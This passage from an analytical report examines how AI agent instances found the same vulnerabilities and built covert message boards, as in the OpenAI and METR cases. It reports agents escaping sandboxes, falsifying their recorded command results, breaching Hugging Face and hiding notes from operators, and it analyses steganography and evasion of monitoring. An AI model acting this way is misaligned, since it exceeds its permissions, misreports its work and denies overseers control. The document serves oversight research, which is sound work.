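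This experiment doesn't show how often two runs of one model find the same flaw. The agents working separately each had a different section, so they had little chance to find the same flaws, and the agents in the group were in contact with each other. Anthropic also ran a group of copies of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which found 41 flaws, but doesn't report how many of these the Mythos group also found.

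A direct test would run one model many times on the same code, with no contact between runs, and compare the weaknesses each run found. With the four weaknesses in the earlier example, each run would find 1.2 on average, and two runs would have an average of 0.84 in common, or 70% of what each found. Adding runs of a second model would show whether the shared weaknesses were easy for any searcher to find or only for copies of the first model. Duplicate reports sent to software maintainers would be harder to interpret, because a maintainer often can't tell whether they came from one model, several models, or people using the same tool.

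Other experiments by Anthropic show how alike copies can be when they choose freely. In one, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code store) called "mvp-game-loop". Two of the 30 agents picked at random would both have chosen that name about 35% of the time. In another, Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction without suggesting a subject, and several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

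A branch name can also be a meeting place, because agents that choose the same one can come across each other's work. But the agents in the game experiment were supposed to share a code repository, and inventing a name is easier than finding a flaw. Even a model that always picks the same title may search a large program in a different order each time, because what it looks at next depends on what it has just read.

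### Rediscoveries in the OpenAI case

OpenAI's agents seem to have made several discoveries more than once in 2026. The two groups that began passing messages through Artifactory on 8 July are one example, and exposed login credentials are another. OpenAI reports that on 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face credential that someone had left exposed on the internet, that other agents found six on 26 May, and that another found 14 on 10 July. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these were the same credentials, but agents in separate runs evidently kept finding the same kind of weakness, which takes little skill to use.

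Some other cases are less certain. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. OpenAI writes that a second agent "independently obtained the same access" later that night, but its account of the episode does not explain how it knows this. According to METR, the board's main coordinator had posted code for reaching the surrounding machine at about 12:43 that day, along with evidence that it worked. The second agent may have read this post or found a way in on its own.

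METR has better evidence that agents invented mailboxes twice. In its reasoning, the second agent described the mailbox as a new convention and didn't mention the one that another agent had announced five hours earlier. Both agents were dealing with a main list of messages that had grown too long. The first had noted that the list took up 14 megabytes, and the second was having trouble with the number of entries. A folder for replies is an obvious solution, so the shared problem may explain the coincidence as much as the shared weights do.

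In a third case, at least three agents apparently learned to falsify the recorded results of their own commands before another agent posted a method that others adopted. One of them had no time to tell anyone because its run ended about 22 seconds after it succeeded. METR warns that its reconstructed times may be wrong, which could change the order. Even if the order is right, the agents may have had a common starting point, because the coordinator had begun assigning related work that morning.

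Agents on both July boards also posted the same method for working out the flags, the hidden answers to their tasks. Both posts referred to a public paper and used very similar wording. One agent may have copied the other, or two instances may have read the same paper and described it in the same way. METR doesn't say when the message on the earlier board was posted or whether either agent had seen the other's message.

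### When agents stop being independent

Once agents read the board, their discoveries no longer fit the Eckhardt and Lee model, in which one searcher's success with a given weakness doesn't change another's chances. Suppose 50 agents each have a 2% chance of finding a weakness on their own. On average one of them finds it, and the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If that agent posts it and the rest read the post, all 50 may soon be using it. An observer who counted users would think the weakness was easy to find, even though each agent had a 98% chance of missing it alone.

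The founder of the main board made a similar mistake when it assumed that agents that had copied its messages had come up with the idea of messaging on their own. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face don't count as 700 separate discoveries either, because one agent posted the credentials it had found and others shared the methods that followed.

Training also connects instances, but in a different way. If the July model learned from the earlier board to look for ways to leave messages, every instance started with a higher θ. Two instances that had no contact during their runs could still count as separate searchers, but their overlap would partly reflect what earlier instances had done.

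A fairer count would include only what each agent found before it first read a message from another agent. METR's transcripts could supply some of this evidence even where the clock times are uncertain, because each transcript still records events in order. To turn the count into a rate, researchers would also need transcripts from agents that searched the same service but never found the board.

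## What the study of hidden messages says about recognition and secrecy

When agents find the same weakness and leave messages there, other agents can read them, and so can anyone else who looks. Steganography is the practice of hiding the fact that a message exists, whereas encryption hides only its content. Research on steganography helps explain how one copy of a model can recognise another copy's message, and whether the people running the copies can too.

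### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter. In Cachin's version of the problem, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000), the warden will move them to a high-security prison at any sign of a hidden message. Letters in code would give them away, so they need to hide their messages in letters that look innocent.

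Simmons's warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery, so the prisoners need to check who wrote each letter. OpenAI's agents had a similar problem on their message board, where any agent could post under any name.

In other respects, the prisoners start with advantages the agents lacked. They know each other and the route their letters take. In Cachin's version, the receiver even knows whether the sender is currently hiding messages. Isolated copies reach the theory's starting point only after they have found a common place and noticed each other.

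### Measuring how well a message is hidden

The warden has to decide whether a letter is ordinary or carries a hidden message, and can go wrong by accusing an innocent writer or by missing a message. How often this happens depends on how much the two kinds of letter differ. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an ordinary letter reads *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a letter with a hidden message reads *x*. Cachin, who presented a first version of this work in 1998, measures the difference by the relative entropy,

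*D* = sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*) × log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

If the two kinds of letter have exactly the same probabilities, *D* is zero and the hiding is perfectly secure, because the warden learns nothing from reading the letter. Otherwise *D* is positive. A system is ε-secure if *D* is no larger than ε.

Suppose the only difference is how often the letters mention the weather.

| | Mentions the weather | Doesn't mention it |
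|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Letter with a hidden message | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Then *D* = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21. A warden who treats every mention of the weather as proof catches three-quarters of the hidden messages but accuses half of the innocent writers. Cachin proved that a warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least 2^(−*D*) of the hidden messages, which is 87% here. Such a warden would actually miss all of them in this case, because innocent letters sometimes mention the weather and sometimes don't.

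Hidden messages are much harder to conceal in a long correspondence. Suppose a prisoner writes 50 independent letters and hides something either in all of them or in none. A warden who accuses the prisoner when at least 32 letters mention the weather has about a 3% chance of accusing an innocent writer and about a 3% chance of missing a guilty one. If the warden keeps the risk of a false accusation fixed, the lowest achievable chance of missing the messages eventually halves with about every five additional letters.

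These calculations assume that the warden knows what ordinary letters look like. Cachin warns that the measure is only as good as that knowledge. An encrypted message that looks like random digits is perfectly hidden among truly random digits, but no warden would let prisoners send each other strings of digits like that.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that hidden messages are harder to detect when language models write them, because nobody has a reliable description of what a model's written reasoning normally looks like. The paper also points out that comparing probabilities can never expose a perfectly hidden message. It proposes looking at what a signal leads its reader to do. This method requires no description of ordinary text, but it works only if the signal has practical consequences.

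METR used a similar idea to find the most influential posts on the OpenAI board. It had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each post changed what its readers did. The top post was a bundle of code for planting altered programs in Artifactory, the package service where the agents had met.

### Leaks through shared resources

The prisoners can exchange letters, whereas OpenAI intended most of its agents to have no contact at all. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered how programs might communicate in such conditions. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem.

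The most obvious leak is through storage, such as a file that the program can write and its owner can read. The program's legitimate outputs, such as the bill for its services, could also carry extra information. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the computer, which another program on the same machine can detect.

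By this classification, the OpenAI board was a storage channel. Lampson thought a system could prevent the misuse of storage fairly easily, and that the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage it contained. In Artifactory, for example, agents left messages in files in May, and later in folder names, the labels attached to stored items and the names of requested pages. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

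He noted that a program can't leak if it calls no other program, but he considered a ban on such calls "quite impractical". A looser rule lets a confined program call others if each is either confined too or trusted not to help it leak. Artifactory met neither condition, because it could reach the internet and didn't keep its users' activity separate.

Lampson also required that a confined program keep nothing from one use to the next. A new instance of a model seems to satisfy this, since it starts with no record of earlier runs. But through training, what earlier instances did can change the weights that later ones start with. The model behind the July board had trained while agents were using the earlier one.

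Lampson's program and its owner can agree beforehand on which channel to use, but copies that have never been in touch can't. If a system has many possible channels, the copies face the same problem as the friends with two cafés.

### A board in plain text

The agents' messages were secret only in that the people who could have stopped them didn't know about them. The press called them secret, as in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), but the agents wrote mostly in abbreviated English. For example, the founder's first request for help on the main July board ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that nothing used the bug's output and that the founder wanted ideas.

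This was not steganography in the strict sense, because the agents did nothing to make their messages look like ordinary entries. Messages on the main board began with "zz", which ordinary entries rarely did. If some ordinary entries could never be messages, *Q*(*x*) is zero for them and the relative entropy is infinite, which is as far from perfect security as the measure allows. In its main transcript search, METR looked for the board's location followed by "zz".

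The files agents shared were harder to read, because agents usually compressed them and split them into pieces. METR could still reassemble 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. Of these, 28 were in a format the OpenSSL software uses for encrypted data. Encryption would have hidden their contents, but anyone looking at the board could see the files were there.

One agent called its discovery a "covert mailbox among agents". Here "covert" meant unapproved, since the operators could have opened the mailbox at any time. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks but only rarely about avoiding human attention. They came closest to disguise in the attack on Hugging Face, where some agents gave malicious material harmless-sounding descriptions.

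The board lasted because nobody with the authority to shut it down was reading it. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether likeness can replace a key

Cachin assumes that the warden knows exactly how the prisoners hide their messages and lacks only a secret key, a piece of random information that the prisoners already share. Without some secret, the warden could decode each letter just as the receiver does. The prisoners don't always need to share the secret, however. In *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, Backes and Cachin study systems in which the sender needs only the receiver's public key.

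Copies that have never been in contact have had no chance to agree on a key. A key lets the receiver recognise and read a message and stops the warden from doing the same. The copies' shared weights may help with the first of these functions.

The agents quickly understood each other's terse messages, which METR tentatively attributes to their similar models and tasks. This suggests that a reader's similarity to the writer can help it understand a message. The human investigators had more trouble. They first took "PHASEONE", the start of the founder's name, for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it referred to an agent. They never worked out what some other phrases meant.

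But the comparison is uneven, because the agents knew things the investigators had to reconstruct. "PhaseOne" was part of the name of the program the founder had to attack. An agent with the same task would have recognised it even if its weights were quite different, and a person who had read the task might have too. The messages may therefore have been clear mainly because the readers had similar tasks.

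The agents didn't all run the same model. Of the 1,196 transcripts that METR's search returned, 1,074 came from OpenAI's internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running either model could use the board, so identical weights were evidently not necessary. But both models came from the same company and may have had similar training, so this doesn't show how well an unrelated model could have used it.

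Being alike also didn't stop the agents from misunderstanding each other. One agent asked another to share a working attack it thought the other had announced. The second replied that its attack targeted a different part of the software, and offered to review the first agent's work if it sent the details. They cleared up the confusion by exchanging more context, as two people would.

Writer and reader matched even more closely when an agent's sandbox reset and erased its recent memory. METR reports that the agent later found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. It had the same weights, task and name as the writer, but it still had to infer that it had sent them, perhaps from the name. That name would have identified the sender to any other reader too.

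Researchers could separate the effects of weights and context by showing the same early messages to copies of the model that wrote them and to copies of a different model, then giving the task materials to half of each group. If shared weights matter, copies of the writer should understand more than copies of the other model that have the same materials. METR could not have run this test on the main research model because it had no way to query that model.

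### What a developer can predict

Even if shared weights let copies recognise each other's messages, they don't keep those messages secret from the developer, who also has the weights. A key protects the prisoners because it comes from a random choice that they know and the warden doesn't. Copies that have never been in contact share no such choice. Each makes its own random draws, but neither the other copies nor the developer can see them.

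The developer's position can in fact be better than a copy's. Two copies in the same situation choose the same place with probability *p*₁² + … + *p*ₙ², the agreement rate. A developer who has run the model often enough to learn the probabilities can watch the likeliest place, and will find any given copy there with that place's probability, *p*ₘₐₓ. This is always at least as high as the agreement rate, because

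*p*₁² + … + *p*ₙ² ≤ *p*ₘₐₓ × (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) = *p*ₘₐₓ.

Under the earlier policy that chose among three pages, the developer would guess a copy's page correctly 70% of the time, while two copies would choose the same page 54% of the time. The copies could do better by reasoning that they should all choose the likeliest page, but the developer could run the model through the same reasoning and find every copy there. Random draws therefore don't give the copies an advantage over the developer.

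Shared context can give copies of a model information that the developer lacks. Suppose half the copies are working on a spreadsheet and always go to one page, while the other half are answering a medical question and always go to another. Two copies with the same task always choose the same page, but a developer who doesn't know the task and watches only one page finds a given copy only half the time. The developer can usually look up the task or watch both pages, but it is harder to know everything an agent has come across since it started.

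The "zz" at the start of the July messages may be an example, since METR thinks a repository called "zzhacked" may have inspired it. If OpenAI had rehearsed the evaluation on a clean copy of Artifactory, without that repository, the founder might have begun its messages differently. Still, it would have been enough for OpenAI to know that blocked agents were likely to leave each other notes somewhere in Artifactory, without predicting such details.

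Even that prediction would have required a realistic rehearsal. In OpenAI's later test, the instructions and software it gives customers sharply reduced break-ins, so a rehearsal that used them could have made the agents look much safer than they were. The founder first used a folder for a message about seven hours after creating its first folder, so a shorter rehearsal would have recorded only some test folders. The founder was prompted to write by other agents' activity in Artifactory, which it would not have seen in a rehearsal that ran agents one at a time.

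Such a rehearsal would be expensive. METR reports that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The number of runs needed depends on how rare the behavior is. If a full launch would bring *k* instances to a place on average, and a developer rehearses a fraction *f* of the launch, the chance of seeing at least one visit is about 1 − e^(−*fk*). For a launch of 20,000 instances, 3,000 rehearsal runs would have about a 95% chance of revealing a place that attracts 20 instances. The chance falls to about 26% for a place that attracts two, although two are enough to make contact. Rehearsals are therefore more likely to reveal places where many copies would gather than places where a few would meet by chance.

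The argument also applies only to people who can run the model. The owners of the German wiki where OpenAI's agents left messages didn't have the weights of a private model, so to them the agents' shared habits were more like a real key, although they could read the messages. After the incident OpenAI encrypted the main research model and shut it down, and according to METR the company's own researchers could no longer use it. Even OpenAI would then have had to restore access before testing where a new copy would go.

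Once copies are in contact, they can create secrets that the developer can't predict, such as the keys that agents used to sign messages on 13 July. The software that makes such keys uses fresh random numbers, so running the model again would produce different keys. The developer could recover the original keys only by finding them in the records or files of the agents that made them.

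## Whether diversity among instances would prevent meetings

If copies meet because they search alike, an operator could try to make them search differently by running several models instead of one, training the copies separately, or giving them different prompts or methods. Instances that found different weaknesses would end up in different places and might never notice each other. This would work less well if the weaknesses that are easy for one kind of searcher to find are also easy for the others.

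### When two kinds of searcher overlap

The Eckhardt and Lee model, which explains why strangers find the same flaws, treats all searchers as members of one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to populations that use different methods. In their work the populations were teams of programmers, but the arithmetic carries over to AI models. Let *a* be the chance that an instance of model A finds a given weakness, and *b* the chance for model B. Both vary from one weakness to the next, and

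mean of *ab* = (mean of *a*) × (mean of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*.

The left side is the chance that an instance of one model and an instance of the other both find a randomly chosen weakness. The covariance is positive if weaknesses that are easy for one model to find tend to be easy for the other, and negative if they tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose a system has four weaknesses, and each model is good at finding a different one.

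| | Weakness 1 | Weakness 2 | Weakness 3 | Weakness 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one A finds it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance that one B finds it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance that two As both find it | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Chance that an A and a B both find it | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The product of the means is 0.09 and the covariance is −0.04, so the mean of the product is 0.05. Two copies of A share at least one weakness about 82% of the time, but an A and a B do so only about 19% of the time.

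The gain comes only from weaknesses that one model is more likely to find than the other. Since (*a* − *b*)² equals *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*, the overlap between the models is the average of the overlaps within each model, minus half the mean of (*a* − *b*)², which in the example is 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05. Using two models from rival companies therefore gains nothing if they write in different styles but are equally likely to find each weakness.

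Adding a different model can make meetings more likely if that model is better at finding weaknesses. Suppose model C finds weakness 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.9. Its pattern is the reverse of A's, so the covariance is negative. But an A and a C both find a random weakness with probability 0.225, slightly more than two copies of A, because C is so likely to find each weakness. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn that if a very different method of developing software produces much less reliable programs, pairing it with the better method can cause more joint failures than using the better method twice.

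### Many instances and few places

The example compares two instances, but operators launch thousands. If 200 copies of A search the system, about 180 of them find weakness 1. If the operator replaces half of them with copies of B, the instances form two large groups instead of one, with about 100 finding weakness 1 and about 100 finding weakness 2.

The two models find weaknesses equally often, so the mixed launch still produces about 240 finds. Even if the operator could spread those finds evenly across the four weaknesses, about 60 instances would reach each one.

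Spreading instances out prevents meetings better when few instances go looking and there are many places to go. Suppose 20 instances from a large launch stray from their tasks, and each goes to one of a set of equally attractive places. There would have to be about 280 places for an even chance that no two instances chose the same one.

A mixed launch still contains many pairs of identical copies. In the wiki game of Tan and colleagues, a Qwen3-8B copy and a Gemma copy rarely chose the same page title. Yet in a launch split evenly between the two models, a random pair would still choose the same title with probability 0.26. That is much lower than with only Gemma (0.64), but only slightly lower than with only Qwen (0.30).

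With three or more instances, diversity can increase the number of meeting places. Suppose model A always checks places 1 and 2, model B places 1 and 3, and model C places 2 and 3. Three copies of A meet at two places, but one instance of each model results in pairs meeting at all three. Littlewood and colleagues report that when three programs vote, using different methods can similarly raise the chance that at least two of them fail together.

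### Separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment with 27 versions of a program written by students at two universities. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the million test cases, and as many as eight failed on the same case. The results disappointed engineers who had hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

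Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and his colleagues objected that the students had not followed the strict procedures it requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had set out to test only whether engineers could assume independence. Stricter procedures might well have reduced the shared failures, but the Eckhardt and Lee model suggests that some would remain.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, systems in which three of the separate versions voted were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some did worse than some single versions. A voting system can benefit from diversity even if its programs sometimes fail together. An operator who wants to prevent all contact between instances needs much more diversity, because one pair is enough to start an exchange.

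Littlewood and Miller also looked for negative covariance, which would make diversity most effective. The correlation between the methods was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

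*CyberInsecurity* (2003), by the security specialist Dan Geer and six co-authors, made a related argument about the software that attackers target. It warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture in which one flaw in Windows could expose most of the world's computers to the same attack, and it urged governments and companies to use a mixture of systems. The paper was about uniform targets. In the OpenAI case the searchers were uniform too, since many copies of one model used the same installation of Artifactory.

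Ken Birman and Fred Schneider replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that this argument was too simple. Varying the software helps against attacks that depend on its technical details, but a uniform system is easier to configure safely. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May depended on permissions, not a technical flaw, so a different package service with the same permissions could have worked just as well.

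### Language models from different companies

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

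Using models from different companies reduced the overlap only a little. In the smaller set, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered much more in that set, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed an estimated 13 points more often than two average models. In the larger set, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a basic design about 8, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.

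Models with different brand names can also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of the link with accuracy. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6% of the questions in a test used for such comparisons contain errors. If the key is wrong and two strong models both give the true answer, they count as making the same mistake.

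Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of them (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of this agreement among the models is reasonable, because some applicants suit the job better than others, just as some weaknesses are easier to find.

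However, choosing a wrong answer from a short list is quite different from searching a large system, and Anthropic has not published how much its two models' findings overlapped.

### Partners from separate training runs

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they have a lot in common before anyone trains them for a particular job. Game-playing programs that learn from scratch lack this common background, and two of them trained separately can turn out very different.

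*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), by Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and Foerster, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. The researchers trained programs by having each play with copies of itself. Partners from the same training run scored about 24 points out of 25, but those from separate runs of the same method scored only about 2.5, because each run had developed its own meanings for the hints.

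The paper explains the problem with a simpler game. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program that practises with its own copy settles at random on one of the nine better levers, so two programs trained in separate runs match only one time in nine. They would do much better to pull the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one a stranger could pick out.

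Other-play trains a program to look for such choices by shuffling options that are equivalent under the rules of the game, so partners can't rely on arbitrary labels. It raised the Hanabi score for partners from separate training runs to about 15, and to about 22 with an additional training task. A later method, described in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), raised it above 23.

Separate training therefore prevents partners from settling on the same option when they must choose among options that differ only in arbitrary ways. It has much less effect when one option stands out for a reason every partner can see. If only one service in a sandbox accepts messages, that service stands out as the odd lever did. The Hanabi programs also had to agree on the meaning of each hint, whereas agents that leave messages in English already share a language.

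### The second model on OpenAI's board

GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model on the main July board, produced 122 of the transcripts that mentioned the board, or about 10%. A different model could therefore find the board and join it. METR estimates that about 5% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on Sol, and that most or all of the others ran on OpenAI's internal research model.

OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched with each model, so these figures don't show whether Sol's agents were less likely to reach the board, or by how much. If 10% of the agents ran on Sol, the two models' agents reached it at about the same rate. If half did, Sol's agents were about one-ninth as likely to reach it as the other model's.

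Based on the published figures, roughly 29% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack (5% of about 700 attackers, or about 35 of 122), compared with about 62% of the research model's agents. Sol agents may have been less willing to take part, but they may also have arrived at a different time or had smaller budgets.

The case is also a weak test of diversity because so much else was the same. One company built both models, and their agents were given tasks from the same evaluation and could reach the same package service. OpenAI writes that it was training several new research models in May and June, when agents first used Artifactory as a message board. It does not say which of the models wrote the early notes, so the earlier boards may also have carried notes from more than one model.

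The agents on the German wiki differed more in their circumstances. They had to look up facts on the web, and *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* concludes that they were probably a separate group from the agents on Artifactory. They still met despite having a different task and different tools, though in a different place. The post doesn't identify their model, so readers can't tell from it whether a difference in model played any part.

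### Different prompts for the same model

Giving copies of one model different prompts or personas is cheaper than running several models. It can change where the copies go, but there is little evidence that it makes them much less alike. Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wu and others, who found that a model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from, and that changing the prompts or sampling settings did not solve this.

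Aharon and colleagues tried three prompt changes in their matching games. Two had little effect on how often models agreed, and the third made them agree more often. But the researchers designed all three to help models coordinate, so we can infer little from the results about prompts meant to make copies choose differently.

Engineers have tried something similar with ordinary software by giving identical copies of a program slightly different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Paul Ammann and John Knight slightly altered inputs that had made a program fail. The program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Changing an agent's prompt may have equally uneven effects. It could keep an agent from finding a weakness that only one line of thought would reveal, but it would do little to keep the agent from finding one that every blocked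 agent comes across.

Varied prompts also don't reduce the number of visitors to a place unless they lower the average chance of a visit. In the earlier launch of 20,000 copies, about 20 visit a shared service. Suppose the operator tells half the copies to be cautious, which lowers their chance of a visit from 0.1% to 0.02%, and the other half to be curious, which raises theirs to 0.18%. About two cautious copies and 18 curious ones will visit, so the total is still about 20.

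The operator would do better to make every copy cautious, which would leave about four visitors. The sharp drop in break-ins that OpenAI saw with ChatGPT's instructions and software also came from changing the conditions for all the agents, without making them more diverse.

### What diversity costs

Littlewood and colleagues note that engineers who use several versions of a program must develop and check each one, and that coordinating the work adds further costs. Airbus accepted these costs for some of its flight software. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

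An AI operator who used several models would have to study each one's habits separately, and might have to use weaker models for some of the work. Adding models also increases the risk of including one that tends to set up message boards. If each model independently has a 10% chance of having this tendency, a launch with five models has a 41% chance of including at least one that does. Using more models therefore raises the chance of some trouble but lowers the chance that every instance behaves badly in the same way.

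Diversity can also defeat the purpose of a test. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out what particular models could do, so it could not have replaced most of the copies of those models with other models. It could have varied the prompts, but differences in scores might then have reflected the prompts as well as the models' abilities.

### Bottlenecks and lasting notes

Even very different models can easily meet if there is only one place to go. Suppose model A reaches it with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.8. The chance that both reach it is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The covariance of their chances across places is zero because there is only one place. Diversity can still reduce meetings if some models are less likely to go looking at all, but it can't send the rest to different places.

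The OpenAI case was close to this, because OpenAI describes Artifactory as "one of the only tools available" to one of the blocked agents in May. Letting agents reach several shared services would have given diversity more chance to prevent meetings, but it would also have given the agents more systems to probe and more places to leave messages.

Notes that persist weaken the case for diversity further, because only one visitor has to start the exchange. Suppose a tenth of the instances run a model that always leaves a note at a shared service, and the rest run models that only answer existing notes. If 20 instances reach the service, the chance that at least one leaves a note is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If 100 reach it, the chance is above 99.99%.

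Once one visitor has left a note, later visitors only have to look where it is and understand it, without having the same idea themselves. Diversity might have delayed the founder's first message on the main July board, but it would have done less to stop the agents that followed the founder's example.

Traces can connect agents that never run at the same time. The agents that regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July ran a different internal model, but they could still use what earlier agents had left there.

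## Whether randomization would prevent meetings, and how isolation compares

An operator with only one model can still randomize what the instances do, so that copies of the same policy act differently, or randomize their environments, so that the same action leads each copy somewhere different. Either method makes two copies less likely to meet on a single try, but they may still meet during a long run because each gets many tries.

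### Random choices by the instances

If an operator could make every instance choose uniformly among *k* places, two instances would choose the same place with probability 1/*k*, because both would choose any given place with probability 1/*k*² and there are *k* places. No other shared policy gives a lower probability, because the sum of the squared probabilities is smallest when they are all equal. For the policy that chose among three pages with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, spreading the choices evenly would lower the agreement rate from 0.54 to 0.33.

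The usual way to make a model's choices more varied is to raise its temperature. Changing the temperature from 1 to *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If an instance picks its page in a single draw, a temperature of 2 turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the agreement rate falls to 0.39.

Raising the temperature also makes rare actions more common. Suppose that at one point in its run an instance has a 99.9% chance of installing a package as intended and a 0.1% chance of starting to explore the package service instead. At a temperature of 2, the chance of exploring rises to about 3.1%. In a launch of 20,000 instances, the expected number of explorers would rise from 20 to about 610. The operator could avoid this by randomizing only the choice of place, but would have to know beforehand which choices matter.

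Random choices have other drawbacks, since they make instances harder for the developer to predict and can help copies that have already met take different roles.

### Repeated search

The 1/*k* result is about one choice each. Now let two instances each try several different places, picked at random from 100. If both try 20, the second instance misses all of the first one's places with probability

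(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (61/81),

which is about 0.007. They therefore have at least one place in common with probability of about 0.99, and on average they have four.

| Places each instance tries, out of 100 | Chance that two instances share at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.99 |

The two instances would need about 600 places to have an even chance of never trying the same one after 20 tries each. With 20 instances making 20 tries each, it would take about 110,000 places to have an even chance that no two of them tried the same one.

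These figures assume that visitors leave lasting traces. If both parties must be in the same place at the same moment, the theory of rendezvous search applies. It usually assumes that no place stands out and that the parties have no common names for the places, which is what an operator would hope to achieve by randomizing. Even then, two parties who each visit one of *n* places at random in every round meet after *n* rounds on average, according to *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph* (2020). With 100 places, they have a 63% chance of meeting within 100 rounds and a 95% chance within 300.

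Players who want to meet can do only slightly better than moving at random if both must follow the same rule. With *n* places to search, Anderson and Weber's mixture of waiting and touring takes about 0.83*n* rounds on average when *n* is large. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm proved in *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (2026) that this rule is not the best possible for four or more places, but their improvement shortens the average for four places by only about 0.04%. Two instances that move at random will eventually meet even if neither wants to.

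### Shuffling a computer's memory

Security engineers have much more experience with randomizing the environment. A program's code and data sit at addresses in memory, and many attacks work only if the attacker knows the address of a particular piece. Address space layout randomization, or ASLR, puts the main pieces at random addresses, typically each time the program starts. An attacker who guesses wrong usually crashes the program.

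The protection from address space layout randomization (ASLR) depends on the number of possible positions. On 32-bit Linux, one kind of memory region could have as few as 256 starting points, and an attack on a 32-bit web server protected by ASLR succeeded after 216 seconds on average. On 64-bit Linux, the same kind of region has about 268 million starting points, too many for ordinary guessing. But an attacker who can make the program reveal an address may not need to guess.

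In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models on the task set of the same name, which OpenAI's agents were working on in July. They first gave the models the tasks with standard defences off, then repeated the solved tasks with the defences on. The table shows how many tasks the two best models solved with the defences off and on.

| | Ordinary programs | Browser engine | Linux kernel |
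|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |

The other five models together fell from 92 successes to 3. These drops are larger than ASLR alone would have caused, because Wang and colleagues switched on other protections at the same time. Some second attempts might have failed even without any defences, since the researchers repeated only tasks that a model had already solved once. Still, the defences stopped most of the attacks, and the strongest models got past them most often.

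A layout chosen once becomes useless after it leaks, so moving-target defences keep changing it. *Adelie* (2022) describes a system that does this for Linux drivers, the parts of the operating system that run hardware, so that a leaked address stays valid for less time. The system also places the drivers at random distances from each other, so learning where one is doesn't reveal the others.

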